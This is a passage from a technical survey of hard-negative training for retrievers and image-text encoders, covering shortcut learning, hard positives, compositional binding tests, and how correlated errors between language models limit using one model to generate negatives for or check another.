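In a blind baseline, a model guesses which item is correct without seeing the image or the query. With one right and one wrong item in each of 400 examples, random guessing would rarely score above 55%. The SugarCrepe results suggest trying several models, including a simple rule based on length and a model trained on part of the dataset. A score near 50% rules out only the cues those models can detect.

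A developer can train a classifier to tell mined negatives from generated ones, then test it on new queries. All the negatives are wrong, so the classifier can't use correctness as a clue. A later section covers a similar check for planted bugs. Strong classifiers will probably detect most generated text, so a high score shows only that a shortcut is available, and the developer still has to find out whether the encoder uses it.

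Huang and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of human-written and machine-written passages and averaged the differences between their vectors. The resulting direction was similar across datasets and retrievers, and removing it from the passage vectors reduced five retrievers' preference for machine-written text to between 10% and 67% of its original size. A developer could remove the same direction from the passage vectors of an encoder trained on generated negatives. If the encoder then became much worse at rejecting new generated negatives but no worse at rejecting mined ones, it had probably been relying on whether a passage was machine-written.

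**Correct items from the same generator.** One test is to have the generator rewrite correct passages without changing their meaning, check that the rewrites still answer the query, and compare their scores with those of the originals. In the example at the start of this section, a rewritten correct passage would score 0.40 and the original 0.70. The comparison should include the encoder as it was before training on generated negatives. Many retrievers already score machine-written text higher at that point, so training could add a penalty that cancels this advantage and leaves the scores equal.

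The rewrites can also go into the training data. To remove the cue, machine-written text has to be equally common among correct and incorrect passages. If three of every 18 negatives are generated, about one in six correct passages should be too. The generated correct passages also need to go through the same steps as the generated negatives, with a prompt that asks for a harmless change instead of a harmful one. Otherwise the encoder could learn to tell an edited passage from a paraphrased one.

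## What altered captions teach image-text encoders

Researchers have run a similar check on image-text encoders trained on hard negatives. They reworded some captions but kept them true, changed others to make them false, and tested whether the encoders could tell the difference.

The alterations target compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine as well as on which words it contains. "The dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog" differ only in who is chasing whom. In "a black dog and a white cat", a reader also has to match each colour to its animal, which researchers call binding. An encoder that only registers which words occur can't make either distinction, and CLIP often behaves this way. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where CLIP matched a picture of an eggplant and a lemon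 to "a purple lemon" instead of "a yellow lemon".

Most tests alter captions in one of two ways. A swap exchanges two words or phrases, such as "black" and "white". A replacement changes one word or phrase to another, as when "brown grass" becomes "blue grass".

Training on such captions became popular through NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2022 along with a test called ARO. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes ARO as more than 50,000 cases covering attributes, relations and word order. In one case, the image-text model BLIP preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with 81% confidence. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (Kwon, Min and Sohn, 2025) reports that NegCLIP improved on CLIP by 23.4% on ARO.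 However, ARO's wrong captions are made by rearranging words, as are NegCLIP's training negatives.

### Captions that change but stay true

A rearranged caption can still be correct. "The open door and the crouched cat" describes the same photograph as "the crouched cat and the open door", while "the open cat and the crouched door" does not. A slightly altered caption that keeps its meaning is called a hard positive.

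In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) built 56,191 examples, each with an image, its original caption, a hard negative from an existing test, and a hard positive. They wrote the replacement words by hand for 14 relations and 24 attributes. For example, where the hard negative changed "next to" to "far from", the hard positive changed it to "near".

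Let $s(c)$, $s(c_n)$ and $s(c_p)$ be the encoder's scores for the original caption, the hard negative and the hard positive. Ordinary accuracy is the share of examples where $s(c) > s(c_n)$. Kamath and colleagues added two measures:

- Augmented accuracy is the share where both true captions win: $s(c) > s(c_n)$ and $s(c_p) > s(c_n)$.
- Brittleness is the share where the false caption comes between the true ones: $s(c) > s(c_n) > s(c_p)$ or $s(c_p) > s(c_n) > s(c)$.

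Random scores would give 50% for ordinary accuracy and 33% for each of the other two measures. People ranked the captions correctly in 97% of the replacement examples they saw and 100% of the swaps. The table gives percentages for the main encoders, with Kamath and colleagues' own encoders in the last two rows.

| Encoder | Replacements: ordinary | Augmented | Brittleness | Swaps: ordinary | Augmented | Brittleness |
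|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Trained with hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Trained with hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP trained on detailed captions from a language model and on negatives with one phrase replaced. On replacements, it beat CLIP by 26 points in ordinary accuracy but by only 2 in augmented accuracy.

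Even those 2 points may not reflect better understanding. An encoder that ignored the image and gave every altered caption a low score would have an ordinary accuracy of 100%. It would rank the two altered captions at random, so its augmented accuracy and brittleness would both be 50%. DAC-LLM's results on replacements look a lot like these, and the hypothetical encoder would also beat CLIP's 46.8%.

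The direction of the errors also fits. DAC-LLM scored the original caption above the false one but the hard positive below it in 38.7% of examples (ordinary accuracy minus augmented accuracy), and did the reverse in only 1.4%. For CLIP, the figures were 14.9% and 8.3%.

Other encoders did better. Kamath and colleagues tested seven earlier fine-tuned versions of CLIP on both alterations. Brittleness rose in 10 of the 14 comparisons with the original CLIP, but augmented accuracy rose in 11. Hard negatives therefore usually helped, though often by much less than the ordinary test suggests.

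### Why "altered" comes to mean "wrong"

During this training, every altered caption the encoder sees is false, so it can minimize the loss just by learning to recognize alterations. This is the same as the origin shortcut, except that the cue is a small edit instead of a language model's style.

On replacements, CLIP gave the original captions an average score of 0.234, the false ones 0.226 and the hard positives, which are altered but still true, 0.229. DAC-LLM gave them 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131, so it scored true altered captions slightly below false ones. For an image of brown grass, it gave "brown grass" 0.152, "blue grass" 0.143 and "chestnut grass" 0.134. DAC-LLM's lower score for original captions could also cause problems for developers who filter web captions using a fixed cut-off for CLIP scores.

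The obvious fix is to also train on altered captions that are still true, called hard positives. Kamath and colleagues had Llama 2 write one for each of 591,753 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and trained CLIP on these along with rule-made hard negatives. As the table shows, this reduced brittleness on replacements from 21.0% to 16.9% and raised augmented accuracy from 55.7% to 58.0%, still far below people's 97%. The gains on swaps were smaller. Training on hard positives without hard negatives taught the encoder the opposite shortcut, that alterations never matter, and augmented accuracy on replacements was only 49.8%.

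The repair also carried over poorly between types of alteration. Training on swaps alone gave an augmented accuracy of 51.6% on replacements, compared with 58.0% for training on both. Training on replacements alone gave 55.6% on swaps, compared with 61.1% for training on both, and left brittleness on swaps at 26.5%, worse than the original CLIP's. Swap-only training did lower brittleness on replacements to 18.6%, but a developer who trains on several kinds of harmful alteration probably needs harmless versions of each.

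Looser paraphrases are not a reliable substitute. Adding them to SVLC, an earlier method, lowered augmented accuracy on swaps from 61.6% to 45.4%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases also make encoders more oversensitive, but their figures are mixed. Brittleness rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps but fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements.

In *Flow-CLIP*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) change the image instead of the captions. They measure how much higher the encoder scores the true caption than the false one, first with the right image and then with an unrelated one, and train the encoder to make this gap larger with the right image. A penalty that depends only on a caption's wording is the same for both images, so it cancels out. They report that this training reduced the encoder's reliance on wording.

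### Methods that do better with two true captions

A later test, SugarCrepe++, gives each image two true captions with different wording, and a model must score both above the false one. DAC-LLM got 89.4% of the replacement examples right on the original SugarCrepe but 53.7% on SugarCrepe++. CLIP got 80.0% and 69.5%, so the extra training made DAC-LLM better than CLIP on the old test but worse on the new one.

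CLIC, the method in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, puts two unrelated photographs side by side and joins their captions. It creates a hard negative by swapping a word in one caption with a word in the other. Four other joined captions are true, including one that only reverses the order of the two sentences. An extra loss term pulls the vector of this reversed caption towards that of the original. Every second training step uses single photographs with their ordinary captions, so that the encoder doesn't adapt only to joined pictures.

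With training data from RedCaps, a set of web images, CLIC raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe++ from 69.5% to 76.0% for replacements and from 45.7% to 61.5% for swaps. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, fell from 63.3% to 62.3%. The text encoder also became slightly worse at recognizing which two of three captions meant the same thing. When the researchers added the components one at a time, the hard negative alone raised the score on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. The SugarCrepe++ score rose only after they added the extra true captions and the term that aligns them, which is consistent with Kamath and colleagues' explanation.

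Kwon and colleagues' READ-CLIP also combines hard negatives with extra true captions. The text encoder has to produce a vector from which a separate, frozen language model can write a different caption of the same image, and it also has to place paraphrases close together. The average score over five compositionality tests rose from 52.0% for CLIP to 64.1%. Their other experiments show roughly where those 12 points came from:

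- Ordinary fine-tuning on the same COCO data brought the average to 57.0%.
- Adding hard negatives brought it to about 62%.
- The two new objectives added the last two points.

Hard negatives therefore added about five points, but roughly two thirds of that gain came from one test, CREPE, whose wrong captions were also generated by a program. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.3% and fine-tuning with hard negatives scored 40.5%.

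The paraphrases also have to be accurate. When Kwon and colleagues replaced a fifth of them with unrelated captions, the average fell to 62.1%, which eliminated the gain from the new objectives. On SugarCrepe++, the score fell from 69.8% to 65.1%, below the 69.3% achieved with hard negatives and no paraphrases. Kwon and colleagues still call the method reasonably robust to such noise.

### Is the single vector to blame?

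All these encoders reduce an image to one vector and a caption to another, then compare the two vectors once. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) argue that the failures come more from this comparison than from what the encoder has learned.

BiSCoR-Ctrl tests models on computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes. Each example has two images and two captions that differ only by a swap of colour, size, material or quantity. To pass, a model must match each caption to the right image and each image to the right caption. NegCLIP scored 83.6% on SugarCrepe, compared with 73.0% for CLIP, but on BiSCoR-Ctrl it scored 1.8%, compared with 1.4% for CLIP. FSC-CLIP, another encoder trained with hard negatives, scored 1.2% on BiSCoR-Ctrl.

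These scores are far below chance. The two correct pairings have to get the two highest of four scores, which random numbers would achieve one time in six, or 16.7%. To see how an encoder can do worse, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the image vectors and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the vectors of their captions. Choosing the right caption for each image requires

$$u_1 \cdot (v_1 - v_2) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad u_2 \cdot (v_1 - v_2) < 0$$

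If the encoder gives the two images nearly equal vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$, both expressions usually have the same sign. The same caption then has the higher similarity to both images, and the encoder fails. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean the vectors contain no information about binding, because even a small constant bias toward one caption can hide it.

Miranda and colleagues then changed only how images and captions were compared. They cut each image into overlapping crops, split the caption into phrases such as "red sphere", and found the best-matching crop for each phrase. They then averaged the match scores for the phrases and the full caption. With no further training, CLIP's score rose from 1.4% to 24.9%, and the score of the largest SigLIP 2 encoder, a newer model of the same type, rose from 4.8% to 56.4%.

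Most of CLIP's gain came from colour, where it reached 76.5%. It scored 15.7% on material, 4.7% on size and 2.5% on quantity, all still below chance. Cropping also removes much of the difficulty, because an encoder shown only the red sphere doesn't have to track which colour belongs to which shape. The result shows that CLIP can recognize the parts of a scene, but that their arrangement isn't easy to recover from its single vector for the whole scene.

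In a second experiment, Miranda and colleagues trained a small network to compare the frozen encoder's outputs for individual image patches and words, so they didn't have to supply the phrases and crops by hand.

| What they trained on top of CLIP | Training data | BiVLC (photographs) | BiSCoR-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 36.8 | 1.4 |
| The whole encoder | COCO | 47.5 | 1.4 |
| The whole encoder | COCO with generated hard negatives | 57.5 | 1.9 |
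| Small network on patches and words | COCO | 45.7 | 15.1 |
| Small network on patches and words | COCO with generated hard negatives | 61.3 | 13.2 |

BiVLC, like BiSCoR-Ctrl, requires matching in both directions, but its captions and many of its images come from COCO. Generated negatives helped a lot on BiVLC and slightly hurt performance on BiSCoR-Ctrl's rendered scenes. The same thing happened with a stronger encoder, whose BiSCoR-Ctrl score fell from 30.0% to 24.0% when generated negatives were added. Miranda and colleagues suggest that noisy negatives encourage shortcuts.

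Swapped captions match an error that CLIP makes, so the second premise, that the negatives include the target's errors, holds at least in part. The third premise, that training on these negatives removes the error, fails because the training helps with photographs like those in the training set but hardly at all with rendered shapes.

Some choice of negatives might still fix a single-vector encoder, since a single vector can in principle record which colour belongs to which object. Wei and colleagues build on LABCLIP, a method that recovers some of this information by applying a learned linear transformation to the caption vector. Much of their improvement in telling word orders apart came from retraining the single-vector comparison. Matching individual patches and words improved binding further but introduced new spatial errors. Bhattacharya cites a result in which SigLIP, also a single-vector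 encoder, reached 67% on the Winoground test when researchers matched captions and images jointly and let the model train itself on the test examples. Miranda and colleagues themselves leave open the possibility that better training objectives could help.

Pham and colleagues' method, published a month before BiSCoR-Ctrl, is an example of such an objective. They argue that a long caption does little to teach an encoder binding, because its words alone usually identify the right image in a batch. Matching a short phrase such as "a red couch" is more likely to require binding, since many images contain a couch and something red. Their method extracts such phrases from ordinary captions and trains the encoder to match each one to the whole image and to the relevant patches. It needs no altered captions, and the trained encoder still compares single vectors.

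Pham and colleagues' SigLIP encoder scored 79.7% on replacements and 55.2% on swaps in SugarCrepe++, compared with 73.5% and 49.8% for the same encoder fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same captions. Retrieval on COCO improved from 80.3% to 82.7%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% before any fine-tuning to 73.5%. These gains show that better training can help a single-vector encoder without hard negatives. Pham and colleagues did not test on BiSCoR-Ctrl, so it is unknown whether the gains would extend to the rendered scenes.

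### Training models that answer questions

Multimodal language models process image patches and words together, so the single-vector problem applies less directly to them. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in Vision-Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Mishra, Saenko and Saligrama, 2025) describes SCRAMBLe, which trains these models to prefer a true caption to an altered one. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the altered captions used to train three other models, reasoning step by step about how to rearrange each COCO caption. After a filter like SugarCrepe's was applied, 57,786 pairs remained.

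One target, Molmo-7B, improved from 49.5% to 54.8% on Winoground, which has 400 sets of two images and two captions with the same words in a different order. It also improved slightly on general question answering but fell from 62.9% to 59.3% on EqBen, a test similar to Winoground. Across the three targets and four compositionality tests, 11 of the 12 scores rose. This is fairly good evidence that one model's negatives can help another, even when nobody has checked them against the other model's errors. The Winoground gain may be slightly inflated because the five examples in the generator's prompt came from Winoground's own captions.

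The quality of the negatives also mattered. When the generator only swapped nouns or adjectives, a second target, LLaVA-1.5-13B, still improved on most compositionality tests. But its score for long answers fell from 36.2 to 30.7, and it sometimes repeated a single character or phrase. With SCRAMBLe's negatives, the long-answer score rose to 38.6 instead. The swap-only set was less than half the size of SCRAMBLe's, so quality may not be the only reason for the difference.

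Newer models do better even without this training. On Winoground, where people score 85.5%, Bhattacharya measured 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and 66.0% when the model first picked out the relevant relations from a list extracted from the caption.

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) examined this kind of training with unusually thorough controls. Its test, CompHall, has 2,860 template-written questions about spatial relations, attributes, counting, and parts and wholes, each with one right and two wrong options. Chodavarapu trained three models on some of these questions, with three random seeds each, and tested the models with and without the image. Further runs used only some types of question for training. To test the models on other photographs, Chodavarapu used spatial questions from CV-Bench, an independent test, and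 asked each one twice, with the two options in both orders. The table gives the models' accuracy on the CV-Bench questions.

| Model | Before training | All question types | Spatial questions only | Other questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 66.1 |

LLaVA-NeXT's gain of 23 points is hard to dismiss. It depended mainly on spatial questions, and accuracy without the image stayed near chance. The gain also extended to new words. Training only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on above-or-below questions from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions.

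On CompHall, though, the same model's score on above-or-below questions fell from 46.3% before training to 41.5% after. Chodavarapu suggests that the model had learned to reject "above" and "below", which had appeared in training only as wrong options. On CV-Bench, both options came from that pair, so rejecting those words would neither help nor hurt. The CompHall comparison has only 41 questions, so this explanation is no more than plausible, but it resembles what Kamath and colleagues found with altered captions.

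Many other results did not improve. After training on all question types, none of the three models got better at counting on CV-Bench, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 48.2%. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, the largest gain was 3 points, for LLaVA-NeXT trained only on spatial questions. On CompHall as a whole, LLaVA-NeXT gained 6.9 points, while the other two models showed no significant change. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on CompHall's spatial questions rose from 41.2% to 47.3%, but it scored 48.0% on them with a blank grey picture, so the image no longer helped.

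Models can answer some questions without the image. For example, they can reject "The pants is wearing the man" from the wording alone. On 500 extra questions about parts and wholes, six models scored between 66% and 95% with a grey picture in place of the photograph.

It isn't clear how much the wrong options contributed to these results. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on CompHall when Chodavarapu trained it on the right answers alone, and 51.5% with the full method. Chodavarapu made this comparison only for LLaVA-1.5, so the wrong options may still have contributed to LLaVA-NeXT's much larger gain. The details of the loss certainly mattered. In the first version of the code, 97% of the positions included in the loss were image placeholders rather than words in the answer, and LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy on CV-Bench fell from 63.1% to 12.6%.

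### Which tests resemble errors that users meet?

A person searching for photographs types one query and gets a ranking of many images, without giving the encoder a second caption that has two words swapped. If the encoder confuses "a black dog and a white cat" with "a white dog and a black cat", the person is affected only if the collection has pictures that fit the wrong description. Winoground and BiVLC are closer to search than SugarCrepe because they include a second image, but the encoder still chooses between only two images.

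Hard positives correspond to a more common situation, in which people describe the same image in different words. One person searches for a dog "next to" a bench and another for a dog "near" it, and a brittle encoder may find the photograph for only one of them. Kamath and colleagues' replacements cover only 38 relations and attributes, but the failure they measure could plausibly occur in real searches.

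Ordinary retrieval tests are even closer to real searches, and the results are mixed. In the CLIC paper's tests on COCO, DAC-LLM placed the right image in the top five for 58.1% of captions, compared with 54.6% for CLIP. But it placed a correct caption in the top five for only 63.3% of images, compared with 74.1% for CLIP. CLIC trained on RedCaps improved on CLIP in both tests, scoring 59.5% and 76.0%. These averages don't show whether binding errors became less common, since most COCO captions can be matched without resolving binding.

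CV-Bench's spatial questions resemble those people might ask multimodal models about their own photographs, though people rarely supply two possible answers. A more familiar complaint is that a model describes objects that aren't there. Across 200 images, Chodavarapu found almost no correlation (about −0.05, with a noisy measure) between a model's accuracy on CompHall and how often LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered questions about whether an object was present. Training also raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 43% to 62% on the hardest set of such questions, where "yes" was right half the time.

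CompHall provides some evidence about which errors the target models tend to make. When LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2 got a spatial question wrong, they chose the opposite direction 71% and 64% of the time, rather than one along the other axis, so an opposite direction is a fairly realistic negative for those two models. LLaVA-1.5 chose the two wrong options about equally often, and in counting questions all three models were about as likely to be off by two as by one. But the models could only choose among errors that the template offered. With a different prompt and no image, Idefics2 still favored the opposite direction, so this tendency may have come partly from the wording.

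None of these tests starts from errors recorded in actual use, so they don't show how many of an image-search system's wrong results come from a swap, a replacement or something else.

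## Whether two models share the same blind spots

A developer with no record of the errors the target model makes in use has to rely on a generator for examples of mistakes. A language model can generate many examples, but they may not include the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, because it doesn't detect them. If the target model makes the same mistakes, the generated negatives will leave them out.

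### Deliberate and sincere errors

Suppose a drug's correct starting dose for children is 5 mg. A generator that gives the correct dose when asked for it can also write 50 mg when asked for a wrong one, which is a deliberate error. Another generator answers 10 mg when asked for the correct dose, which is a sincere error. Saying that this generator "believes" 10 mg means only that it gives that answer when asked for the correct one. In the terms of earlier sections, deliberate errors are planted errors written by a model, and sincere errors are real errors.

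The argument that deliberate errors have a blind spot runs as follows:

1. To write a deliberate error, the generator picks a change that it takes to make the item wrong.
2. It doesn't take its own sincere errors to be wrong.
3. So it can't knowingly write one of them and label it as wrong.
4. The target model shares some of the generator's sincere errors.
5. So the generator's deliberate errors leave out part of what the target gets wrong, except by accident.

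Suppose the correct dose is 5 mg, but both the generator and the target model give it as 10 mg. Without a reference text, the generator might create a negative by changing 10 mg to 50 mg, an error the target doesn't make. It might also change 10 mg to 5 mg, which would be a false negative because the correct dose would be labeled as wrong.

One objection to the argument is that a model can describe a mistake it never makes. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) trains models to reason from a student's misconception to the wrong answer it would produce, without using any examples of human errors. The blind spot therefore covers only errors that both the generator and the target make. But a generator that can describe other errors won't necessarily produce a realistic mix of them. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of model-written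 buggy programs for students' work and rated them more plausible than the students' real ones. More than two thirds of the model-written bugs were faulty conditions or boundary mistakes, while 28% of the students' programs fitted none of the named categories. That study simulated people's errors, but a developer who picks negatives for a model by how convincing they look could also end up with an unrealistic mix.

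An alteration can also match, by chance, an error the generator doesn't know it makes. Suppose the generator wrongly believes a dose is 10 mg and is given a correct passage that says 5 mg. If it happens to change the dose to 10 mg, the label "wrong" will be accurate because the original passage was correct. A program that chose at random among nine other doses, including 10 mg, would do this one time in nine. The generator would probably do it less often, since it is looking for a dose that seems wrong.

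The third objection limits the argument most. If the developer has reference answers, the generator can try to answer the questions, and the developer can keep the wrong answers. *Critique to Verify* did this with mathematics problems. Step 3 then no longer matters, because the label comes from the reference answer. The argument applies in full only when the generator supplies both the error and the label.

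### Can a model judge what it writes?

Step 2 assumes that a model judges each item consistently, which is often untrue. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had nine models write either a true or a false example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its output was an example of the concept. GPT-4o's answers contradicted the original instruction about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. For o3-mini, the figure was under 2%. So some generators' own judgments would sometimes contradict the labels on their deliberate errors.

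Models also make sincere errors that they can recognize. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often correct an error presented as someone else's but miss the same error in their own output. The paper's measure of this gap averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A developer might therefore get better labels by showing a model its own answers as if someone else had written them.

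The best-known evidence of a gap between producing and judging answers is *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. In a news-summary task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A model like that could write a good hard negative but be unable to confirm that the answer was wrong.

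Those models are now very old, and later work is more favourable to models as judges. *UQ* (2025) found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models were typically better at selecting solutions than at writing them. Neither result contradicts the 2023 one, since a model can judge better than it produces and still judge worse than people. *UQ* also found that the model that answers best isn't always the one that checks best, so a developer may want to use different models for writing negatives and for labelling them.

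### How much do models' errors overlap?

Step 4 is an empirical question. Suppose the target errs on 20% of items and the generator on 15%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of items. If the generator were wrong on half of the items the target gets wrong, both would be wrong on 10%. The overlap can't exceed 15%, the generator's error rate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that connects these figures. If the error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors, the share of items that both get wrong is

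$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, an overlap of 10% corresponds to a correlation of 0.49.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25 for their outputs and 0.28 for one type of probe, a difference within the margin of error. A model that accepts more claims will share more false acceptances with any other model, so they first adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. Pairs of models then both accepted 13.3% of false claims based on their outputs and 9.1% based on the probes. The rate was lower for the probes only because they were more accurate, not because their errors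 were more independent.

At a correlation of 0.25, the target and generator in the example would both be wrong on 6.6% of items, which is a third of the target's errors. This is only a rough guide, since the correlation comes from different models and tasks.

A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. With more options, two models can both be wrong but give different answers, in which case the generator's error isn't an example of the target's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models only on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Counting only questions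 that both models missed keeps correct answers from inflating the agreement, but it doesn't measure how often both models fail.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because certain wrong options tempt almost everyone. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) found that when a model answered a four-option question wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. For a developer who wants examples of the target model's errors, it doesn't matter whether the models or the questions cause the agreement.

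Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both aspects in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the figure for two independent models with the same accuracies. If they give the right answer average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and every question has $m$ options, it is

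$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

On four-option questions, two models with accuracies of 80% and 85% would be expected to agree on 69% of items if their answers were independent, and CAPA would be 0. If they are instead both wrong on 10% of items and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they are both right on 75% of items and agree on 81%, so CAPA is 0.39.

CAPA corrects for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for confidence. It does not correct for tempting wrong options, because it assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers, and Kim and colleagues found the same. If the trend has continued, a stronger generator makes fewer errors, but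 a larger share of them will match a strong target's errors.

A much higher figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

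The correction for leaked answers is useful, but models' errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated, because each error is calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters' guesses varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 on events that happened half the time. The 0.77 therefore isn't comparable with Gorbett and colleagues' 0.25, and is weak evidence of how much the models' knowledge overlaps.

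### What overlap helps and what it hurts

When the two models' errors overlap more, the errors the generator makes when trying to answer correctly are more useful as examples, but the generator detects fewer of the target's errors. The table continues the example for 100 four-option questions. It assumes that the generator checks the target by answering each question itself and rejecting any answer that differs from its own.

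| Per 100 questions | Independent errors | Generator errs on half the target's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1 | 6 |
| Share of the generator's 15 errors that match the target's | 7% | 40% |
| Target's 20 errors that the generator rejects | 19 | 14 |
| Target's right answers that the generator rejects | 12 | 5 |

With more overlap, the generator's sincere errors are about six times as likely to match the target's, but the generator misses six of the target's errors instead of one. It also rejects fewer right answers, which partly offsets this by lowering the share of false negatives among the rejected answers. The missed errors are still a problem because the training set contains none of the errors that both models accept as correct.

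Experiments in which models check answers are consistent with this. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models checked their own answers, those of related models, and those of models from other families. The benefit of checking was measured as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. In the table's example, this benefit would be 19 points with independent errors and 13 points with the larger overlap. In the experiments, the benefit for strong reasoning models was close to zero when a model checked itself, higher within a family, and highest across families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

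The benefit was also larger for mathematics and logic than for factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Giving a drug dose relies on factual recall, so a second model may be least useful as a checker in the kind of case that worries clinicians.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias among judges that graded written answers without a reference. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers corrected for accuracy.

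### Choosing where the errors come from

Using another company's model can reduce shared blind spots, but the benefit varies. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, so a less accurate model from another family can cancel out the improvement. The share accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring the overlap is better than inferring it from the company's name.

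Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage in using checkers from a different model family than Gorbett and colleagues did. This is perhaps because Lu's checkers read full solutions, where a familiar style of reasoning could mislead a related model, while Gorbett's models judged short, fixed claims.

**Several generators.** Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An error was any answer that differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes among $k$ models is

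$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% of the shortfall from independent voting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

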